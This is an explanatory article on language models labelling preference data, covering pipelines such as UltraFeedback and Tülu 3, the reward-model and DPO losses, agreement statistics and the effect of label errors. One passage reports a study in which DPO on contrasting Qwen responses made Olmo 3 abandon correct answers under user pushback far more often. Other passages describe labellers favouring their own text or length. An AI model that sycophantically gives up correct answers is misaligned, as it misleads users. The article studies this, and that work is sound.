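# Choosing language models to label preference data, and the effects of contamination

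## How language models label preference data

Developers usually train a chat model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it with preference data. This data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, with the response judged better marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the first systems of this kind, people chose the better response. Developers now often give the task to another language model, called the labeller, and train the chat model on its choices.

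Cost explains much of the change. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one machine-made pair at one to two US cents in a pipeline from November 2026, including both writing the responses and choosing between them. It estimates that a human-labelled pair costs about 1.30 dollars, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project. At the machine price, a model can label hundreds of thousands of pairs, and any systematic error in its choices recurs throughout them.

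### One prompt through the pipeline

This section describes the design that *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set out and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) revised. Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Models much stronger than the one that labelled its preference data now exist, but pipelines from 2025 and 2026 still build on the data, code and recipe that the institute released.

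Suppose the prompt asks for a two-sentence explanation of the tides. The pipeline draws four models, called generators, at random from a pool, and each writes a response. The Tülu 3 pool held 22 outside models, from the small Falcon 7B up to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for some prompts Tülu's own fine-tuned model supplied one of the responses. Cui and colleagues wanted the pool to include strong and weak models of the same series so that a given writing style would appear at several levels of quality, and style alone would not predict which response wins.

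The labeller, GPT-4o, next rates every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and the pipeline averages the four ratings. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 |

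Response A has the highest mean, so it becomes the chosen response. The pipeline picks the rejected response at random from those with a lower mean, in this case C. The training set keeps only the prompt, A and C. It doesn't record the 1.5-point margin, so a pair of A and B would have appeared to show an equally strong preference. Averaging also gives B, which is adequate in every respect, the same mean as D, which is fluent but gets the facts wrong.

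Rating aspects separately may help. Cui and colleagues trained one classifier on averaged aspect ratings and another on a single overall score. On a set of human comparisons that neither had trained on, the first classifier predicted 65.2% correctly and the second 62.0%; on three other sets they were within a percentage point. Cui and colleagues point out that the gain may come from seeing the responses side by side, because GPT-4 gave the aspect ratings with all four responses in view and the overall scores one response at a time.

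The choice of the rejected response matters too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, describes trying to modernise this pipeline with a better labeller, GPT-4.1, and newer generators. Performance fell below that of the older dataset. The team suspected that most of its generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses barely differed. It then included responses from weaker models in every set and rejected the worst response instead of a random lower-rated one. Both changes were critical to the quality of the pairs.

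Other pipelines skip the ratings and ask for a direct comparison. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) showed the labeller two responses and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of presentation can affect the result, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Banerjee and colleagues asked their labeller 32 times per pair, in random order, and took the majority vote. On average, about 92% of the votes on helpfulness pairs matched the majority, and 88% on summaries. The labels are therefore stable, though they may still disagree with people's judgements. Whatever the method, almost everyone reduces the judgements to chosen and rejected before training, as Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

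### From pairs to a trained model

A preference classifier learns from such pairs to predict which response the labeller would prefer. The usual kind is a reward model: a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the score. To get from scores to preferences, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

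Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

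where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable weights of the classifier, $D$ for the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over that set, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm.

In the tides example, if the half-trained classifier scores A at 1.2 and C at 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The formula then gives A a 69% chance of being preferred, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If further training widens the difference to 2.0, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the two initial scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 31% and the loss 1.17.

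The strength of the correction on each pair equals one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the label, which gives 0.31 when its prediction already matches the label and 0.69 when it does not. If the labeller marks the worse response as chosen, but training on the other pairs has led the classifier to score that response lower, the loss on the pair is high and the correction is strong. This is because the formula uses only the predicted probability, regardless of whether the label is wrong or the classifier has yet to learn the case.

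Lee and colleagues kept some of the information that a binary label discards. If the labeller gave one response a probability of 0.6, they trained the classifier towards 0.6 rather than 1. With a binary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, but with a target of 0.6 it is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, so the classifier learns only a slight preference.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the chat model directly on the same pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss but replaces the score with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. The new score measures how much more probable a response is under the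 model in training than under the reference copy. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

### Four roles for a model

A language model can enter this process at four points. It can write responses (generator), decide between them (labeller), serve as the starting point that developers turn into a classifier (base model), or score the finished product in a test (evaluator). With DPO, the chat model in training takes the place of the classifier's base model. Published pipelines fill the roles in different ways:

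| Pipeline | Generators | Labeller | Base model | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-13B | None for the classifier; human labels from four older datasets |
| Lee and colleagues | Responses from older human-labelled datasets | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS | None; people judged |
| Lambert and colleagues | 22 outside models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, plus Tülu 3's own | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, in one of the tests |
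| Banerjee and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | Qwen3-32B | Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b |

GPT-4 wrote some of the responses that it then rated. Google used PaLM 2 models as both the labeller and the base model. Banerjee and colleagues used a different model for each role, but there were still connections between them. The labeller belongs to the same family as one of the three models they trained, and the generator and another of the three both descend from Llama 3.1. The generator had also been fine-tuned partly on text from GPT-4o, whose developer, OpenAI, made the evaluator.

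Shared lineage between models can also help. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model works best for reinforcement learning when it shares its lineage with the chat model it trains, and that results can drop sharply when it does not.

The choice of models that generate the responses matters as much as the choice of labeller, because a model trained on a pair learns every difference between the two responses, including unintended ones. Half of the main preference data for Olmo 3 was made without a labeller, by always taking the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 dropped a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO,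 although the pairs contained no open example of this behaviour. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with chosen and rejected swapped gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in to pushback far more often than the smaller one, and training on the contrast between them made Olmo 3 do so more often too. Training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, which had responses from many models, produced less than half the increase seen with the full dataset.

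### Three problems called contamination

Once one model or family fills several roles, three separate things can go wrong, and the literature uses "contamination" loosely for all of them.

**The labeller's own text is sometimes among the responses.** UltraFeedback used GPT-4 both to write responses and to label them, and Tülu 3 did the same with GPT-4o. If response A in the tides example came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o gave the top mark to its own work. The mark may be fair, since a strong labeller is often a strong writer too. But it may also reflect self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text from others. Self-preference would put wrong labels into the training set and so change the trained model.

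**The evaluator is related to the labeller or to a generator.** The evaluator may then favour traits that the related model put into the training data, so the trained model's test score can be too high even if the model itself is sound. This is called preference leakage. In Tülu 3, for example, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote some of the responses in the preference data and later served as the evaluator in HREF, a test of instruction-following. Lambert and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human judges among the candidates they tried. It is hard to tell which way any bias would run, because HREF compares each model with a fixed opponent, which was also a Llama model.

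**Test-set contamination** occurs when test items are in the training set, and it can arise without any labeller. UltraFeedback included all the questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is a problem only if a model trained on the data is then tested on TruthfulQA. Lambert and colleagues planned to run that test, so they used a version of UltraFeedback without those questions.

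Test-set contamination and labeller bias need different remedies. Removing test questions from the training data does not stop a labeller from favouring its own prose. An unrelated evaluator can expose an inflated score, but it cannot correct the labels used to train the model.

### From human comparisons to mixed pipelines

Before 2022, preference labels for language models came from people. A crowdworker read a prompt with two model responses and marked the better one, and a typical project needed tens of thousands of these labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of this work at Anthropic with a language model. For each pair of responses to a harmful prompt, the model answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a written principle, drawn from a list of about ten. People still labelled helpfulness, so the first large experiment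 with AI feedback used both human and AI labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. However, they had been instructed to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the new method was designed to remove evasiveness.

Lee and colleagues ran the more direct comparison, in which people and PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs. They compared the summarisers trained on each set of labels with a baseline fine-tuned on example summaries but not yet trained on preferences. Human judges preferred the summariser trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference within the noise. When judges compared the two summarisers directly, they preferred each half the time. Because the judges were people, the scores could not have been inflated by a model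 judge favouring a related model. UltraFeedback then extended the method from narrow tasks to general chat, with nearly 64,000 prompts, and Tülu 3 scaled it up to more than 270,000 pairs for its smallest model.

Several recent pipelines combine human and model labelling without simply pooling the labels. Banerjee and colleagues tried pooling with a fixed budget of 13,000 dollars, and on average the mixture did no better than the better of the two sources alone. Lee and colleagues also saw no gain over human labels from combining the two. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, instead used human labels to guide the models' labelling. People verified a small "gold" set under a strict protocol. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt, and a reward model was trained on the output. Its errors on the gold set determined which pairs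 the models labelled next. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, an automatic stage filtered the rest, and 26 million of 40 million pairs were kept.

Even the annotators who produced the gold labels in that project could consult search engines and language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. For questions about code, they had a model run the program.

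## Measuring how well a labeller predicts human preferences

Before handing the choice of responses to a model, developers want to know how often its choices would match people's. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of preference pairs on which the labeller picks the same response as the human reference label:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = h_i\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\hat{y}_i$ the labeller's choice on pair $i$ and $h_i$ the human label. The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing between two responses gives 50%. The highest achievable score is harder to determine, because people disagree with one another and no labeller can match them all.

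Many of the recent measurements come from studies of evaluators, but picking the better of two responses is the same task in either role.

### How often people agree

How often two people agree depends heavily on the task. In a dataset used by Lee and colleagues, two people comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed on an estimated 73–77% of pairs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement between experts who compared chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench test set and could also declare a tie. For the persuasiveness of arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56%, barely better than chance. Annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), who only had to decide whether a response broke a given rule, agreed 88.9% of the time.

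The rates at which human annotators agree with each other are the natural benchmark for a labeller, but a labeller can exceed them. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the more popular response 85% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of pairs. A labeller that always picked the more popular response would do better, agreeing with any one annotator on 85% of pairs, because it would be more consistent than a single person.

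Using a majority vote as the reference label widens the gap. On the same assumptions, a labeller exactly as reliable as one annotator would match the majority of three annotators on about 81% of pairs, while two annotators would match each other on about 75%. This probably explains part of the result in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where the model matched the human majority on 72% of pairs and people matched each other on 56%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar lead for models over people and notes that the comparison is asymmetric because the majority vote has already removed some individual noise.

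### Correcting for chance

Some agreement would arise even if the labeller ignored the responses. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_e$ is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their overall habits, such as choosing the first response 60% of the time, but chose without regard to content. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For two responses in random order, $A_e$ is about 0.5, so an agreement rate of 75% corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. A third option, the tie, lowers the agreement to expect by chance. That is why the 66% for MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of 0.49 and not 0.32.

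Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a dataset always pairs a strong generator with a weak one, and both the people and the labeller choose the strong one 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.22, whereas it would be 0.72 if the choices had split evenly. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives this as a reason why kappa can be low when raw agreement is high.

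Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among groups of annotators and can be interpreted in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Alpha also handles ratings on a scale. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which compared responses in dementia-care dialogues, the model's labels matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. The three people who judged each pair had a kappa of 0.52, but this again measures their agreement with one another, not with the majority.

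He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, removed this advantage by holding out one person at a time and scoring both that person and the model against the median rating of the others. One of their datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 reached 0.75 against their median, below the 0.78 that a held-out person reached. Comparing GPT-4's score with the alpha among the six people, which was 0.69, had made it seem to do better than a person.

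The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same messages, and each fell significantly below the held-out person on every criterion in all three of the study's datasets. The study used ratings on a scale, so a model that ranked the items as people do but rated them more harshly would lose points that it would keep in a pairwise comparison.

He and colleagues also found that comparing models with people only on disputed items can be misleading. Models often seem to outdo people on these items, but a held-out person put in the model's place showed a similar lead. Selecting items on which a group of annotators disagrees necessarily lowers that group's agreement, so anyone outside the group looks good by comparison.

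### When a model may replace an annotator

None of these measures comes with a threshold. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed, gives a yes or no answer in five steps:

1. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
2. The tester sets one annotator aside. On each item, the model earns a point if it matches at least as many of the remaining annotators as the absent one does. The absent annotator earns a point on the same terms, so a draw gives a point to both.
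3. The tester compares the model's share of points, $\rho^f$, with the annotator's, $\rho^h$. A paired t-test determines whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model: 0.1 if it would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. The tester repeats this for every annotator and applies a correction for running several tests at once.
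5. If the model passes against at least half of the annotators, it may replace them.

In an invented example with 100 pairs, the model earns 80 points and an expert earns 88. The average difference is 0.08 per pair, with a standard deviation of 0.56. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.08 − 0.2) / (0.56/√100), or about −2.1, and the p-value is about 0.02, so the model passes against this expert before the correction in step 4. With the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, the statistic would be about −0.4 and the model would fail. A model can therefore pass despite being somewhat worse than the annotator, as long as the shortfall is probably smaller than an allowance that someone chose based on cost.

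Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which annotators compared chat responses, and so the closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of those comparisons, slightly above the 66% on which two experts agreed, yet with a plain prompt it failed the test against all three experts. The failure may reflect the labels as much as the models, because inconsistent annotators make the test harder to pass by leaving the remaining annotators as a noisy target.

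### What labellers have scored

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as labellers of summaries. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose the same position, first or second, after the two summaries swapped places.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
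| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% |

The largest model scored just above the 73–77% for people. But Lee and colleagues had kept only the pairs that the original annotator labelled with high confidence, which were presumably easier. On dialogue data, their best prompts reached 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

Much more capable models now produce similar figures. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted a data-analysis task and voted between two complete reports on it. On 500 of these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the user's vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Each comparison had a single voter, so these rates can't be compared with how often two people agree. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched the reference label on 75% of pairs from a helpfulness dataset and 65% of pairs from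 Stack Exchange. Each source supplied only 40 pairs, so the true rate for the 75% result could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3% on a benchmark of human preferences in Liu and colleagues' 2025 results. The tasks differ too much to draw a trend line through the scores. But scores have stayed between about 65% and 75% while models have improved greatly, which suggests that disagreement among people accounts for a good part of the limit. It probably does not account for all of it, since current models also scored lower than the held-out person in He and colleagues' study.

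Correctness benchmarks don't have this limit, because each item has a right answer. In RewardBench 2, the model usually has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25%. In 2025, Malik and colleagues reported averages of 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. Both models did much better on mathematics than on precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter. Gemini scored 89.8% on mathematics and 61.9% on precise instructions, while Claude scored 74.9% and 41.9%. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics and code, so these scores probably understate what a current labeller would achieve.

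The two kinds of benchmark measure different abilities, and a developer should choose between them based on what the labels are for. A high score on checkable answers is weak evidence that a labeller can predict which prose people prefer.

### Order, instructions, examples and reasoning

The same model can produce different agreement rates depending on how developers question it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, order of presentation had the largest effect, at least for small models. For more than half of the pairs, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position after the summaries were swapped, so the label from a single query would have depended on which summary came first. When the largest model chose the same position both times, it was nearly always the first, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

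Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, counters this bias. If a labeller gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and A wins. If it gives 0.7 to whichever response comes first, the average is 0.5, which correctly shows no preference. Averaging doubles the number of queries. Randomising the order needs no extra queries and keeps the bias from consistently favouring one generator, but the bias still causes errors in individual labels.

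Wording had smaller effects. Lee and colleagues compared a short instruction, which essentially asked which response was better, with a detailed one like those that human annotators receive. They also tried adding worked examples or asking for reasoning before the choice:

| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
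| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

With three to four thousand pairs per task, differences of less than a point could easily be noise. Reasoning helped a little with the short prompt, and examples clearly helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model could already do the task without examples and that the examples interfered.

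The alternative annotator test gave partly opposite results. Four examples improved nearly all of the models, while reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. The gains from examples were large when models rated summaries on a scale, and Calderon and colleagues attribute this to the examples showing how people distribute their scores. Choosing between two responses involves no such scale, and on the MT-Bench comparisons examples changed accuracy by at most three points and sometimes lowered it.

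The criterion can matter more than the phrasing. When Calderon and colleagues split the summary ratings by aspect, most models passed the test on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. Naming a criterion in a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee that a labeller can judge it, and developers need to check each criterion separately.

### Equal scores, different errors

Two labellers that each match people on 67% of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 66% of them, if they never made the same mistake. The three models in DSArena had nearly identical agreement rates, but when Sun and colleagues used each model's choices to rank the 12 systems, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. All of these rankings, including the human one, are rough because they are based on 500 pairs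 spread over 12 systems.

Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the models did so 56.7% of the time on average. The models more often chose the analysis with more tool calls and generated files. In 37 comparisons, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct report in 68–78% of these cases, while users did so in 40.5%. This is weak evidence that the models were right, because they themselves judged which report was more correct. But it shows why a developer who wants sound analyses might not want a labeller to match users more closely.

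Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined such patterns in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They estimated how much each feature of a response changed its chance of winning, holding the other features constant. The table gives the change in that chance, in percentage points, when a response exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

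| Judge | More citations | More varied citations | Longer response | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.5* | +1.8* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1* | +7.5* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.4 | +5.2* | +11.1* | +13.5* |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.4 | +6.2* | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | −12.8* | +7.0* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

Three of the models favoured length, which had no reliable effect on people's preferences here. Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained specifically to compare responses, did not favour length but penalised extra citations far more than people did. An agreement rate would hide these differences because it gives only one number per model. When Hou and colleagues told the models to ignore length, 97–99% of the models' decisions stayed the same.

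In a second, smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, people marked down responses whose citations did not match the reference list, but none of the four models did so to a significant degree. Only the people could open the cited sources, which may explain some of the difference. People in this dataset also strongly favoured longer responses, so the preferences a labeller has to predict vary with the annotators and questions.

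### Agreement among models

Developers sometimes lack human labels and check a labeller against other models instead. High agreement can be misleading, because models that learned from similar data may share the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, with each answer rated by three people and five models. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

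| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, which the study classes as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The models' agreement therefore came partly from something that people weighed differently. On task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements, the models' agreement with people was much closer to the level of agreement among people. The items, models and people were the same throughout, so this difference came from the criterion. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for self-preference in a separate health dataset and found no sign of it.

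In that health dataset, models also chose between two answers, as a labeller does. Kappa was 0.45 between models and 0.13 between models and people. The human labels came from a merged pool of annotators, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lower agreement with people comes from annotators disagreeing with each other.

Other results are consistent with this. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in responses, eight models agreed with each other on 69–73% of items, but their majority vote predicted human choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, three models agreed closely with each other, but their average score predicted the average score of three people less well than a second group of three people would have. The models' average correlated with the people's average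 at 0.78, which is higher than the correlation of about 0.71 between two individual people. But averaging removes noise from both sides, and the standard Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the effect of averaging, gives a correlation of about 0.88 between two groups of three people.

### Whose labels are the reference?

An agreement rate counts the human label as correct even when it is wrong, so a labeller that gets those cases right has a lower rate. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) looked at pairs of texts that a language model and earlier human annotations had ranked in opposite ways. Four new annotators, who did not know which ranking came from which source, mostly sided with the model.

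Human labels may also be influenced by language models. The annotators behind Liu and colleagues' gold labels, for example, could consult language models. If a model's opinion affected their decisions, a labeller related to that model may score well partly because it agrees with the model. A labeller may also have seen a public dataset's human labels during training, which would raise its score too.

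Correctness benchmarks can have the same weakness. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge whether each response was accurate, kept the responses on which both agreed, and checked a sample by hand. A labeller that shared those two models' misconceptions would get credit for them wherever the manual check missed the error.

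## How much a labeller's accuracy matters to the trained model

A labeller that matches the human reference labels on 65–75% of pairs contradicts them on the other 25–35%. How much these errors harm the trained model varies widely between experiments. In some, labellers of unequal strength produce almost identical chat models, while in others a flaw in the labelling ruins the trained model. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

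### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and the labeller reproduces their choice but flips the label at random with rate $e$. It then marks A as chosen with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $e = 0.2$, a 70% preference for A becomes 62%. An even split stays even, and any preference above 50% stays above 50% as long as $e$ is below 0.5. The classifier still learns that A is better, but it learns a smaller gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, 70% corresponds to a score difference of 0.85 and 62% to 0.49.

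More data makes up for random errors. The errors shrink the preference from 20 points away from an even split to 12, so it takes roughly three times as many labels to establish it with the same certainty. With 100 labels on comparable pairs, the observed share would typically fall within 5 points of 62%, and with 10,000 labels, within half a point. At one or two cents per label, tripling the number is affordable.

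The smaller gap may not matter much either. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because a developer who picks the best of several responses gets the same one from any scores in that order. The size of the gap matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Smaller score gaps carry less weight relative to that penalty, but developers can offset this by lowering it.

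Real errors are probably more common on close pairs than on clear ones. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that the chance of a correct label rises with the true difference in quality, from 50% for equally good responses towards 100%. Under this assumption, the labels still put the responses in the right order, because the better response never gets less than half of them. But their proof that a trained classifier recovers the order requires labels that are right more than 90% of the time on most pairs. They also ran more than 12,000 experiments across six levels of label noise and different base models, datasets, amounts of data and ways of choosing pairs. Ordinary classifiers that predict whether a single response won were an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry model in these experiments.

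A labeller with a consistent leaning breaks the assumption. Suppose it adds a bonus $b$ to the score of any response with some feature, such as bullet points. The probability that it marks A as chosen is then

$$q = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 otherwise. With $b = 0.4$, two equally good responses, only one of which has the feature, split about 60 to 40. A response that people prefer 57% of the time leads its rival by 0.28 in score. If only the rival has the feature, the lead becomes a deficit of 0.12, and the better response wins only 47% of the labels. Further labels make the classifier more certain of the wrong order, because the bonus is part of what it learns.

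An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. One labeller might pick the wrong response on a random quarter of pairs, and another on exactly the quarter where only the worse response has the feature. Both match the human majority on 75% of pairs. With enough data, a classifier trained on the first labeller's choices ranks nearly all pairs correctly, while one trained on the second labeller's choices keeps getting the same quarter wrong.

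A labeller can also repeat an error without having a leaning. It may misjudge a particular physics question every time, but if its mistakes on other questions are unrelated, together they act much like random noise on a classifier trained on all of them. Errors do lasting damage when they correlate with something the classifier can detect, such as length, which three of the four models in Hou and colleagues' study favoured.

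### Comparisons that change only the labeller

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues had five labellers rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a chat model with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives the average over twelve benchmarks and the scores on three of them. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 uses an evaluator to compare chat responses.

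| Labeller | Average | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The best and worst averages in the Tülu 3 figures differ by only 0.7 points. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a closely related model with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts and treated differences in average score below 0.8 points as noise. Their average covered four benchmarks, so it is noisier than the Tülu 3 average, which covered twelve, and the Tülu 3 figures may still contain a small real difference. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o largely because it was cheap and easy to use.

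The comparison does not include the model before preference training, so it is unclear how much the 10,000 pairs changed the model. If they changed it little, even a poor labeller could not have done much harm.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report larger effects in *AIR*. They started from Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8B model and kept the prompts and the number of pairs fixed while varying the labelling. One experiment compared Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 84.0 on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), with a 27B reward model that led the benchmark with 94.3. The chat model trained on Llama's labels still did better on every test, by 1.4 points on average.

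A second experiment used Llama throughout and changed only the prompt. The average in the table covers five benchmarks, three of which appear separately.

| Labelling prompt | Average | ArenaHard | LiveBench | Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 55.77 |
| One response at a time | 43.45 | 33.8 | 26.4 | 58.27 |
| Two responses together | 41.47 | 31.9 | 24.8 | 57.86 |
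| Two, with an explanation | 41.75 | 32.7 | 23.8 | 57.90 |
| Two, with general guidelines | 41.30 | 31.8 | 23.5 | 57.61 |
| Two, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 | 31.9 | 22.9 | 57.64 |
| Two, with task-specific guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 57.68 |

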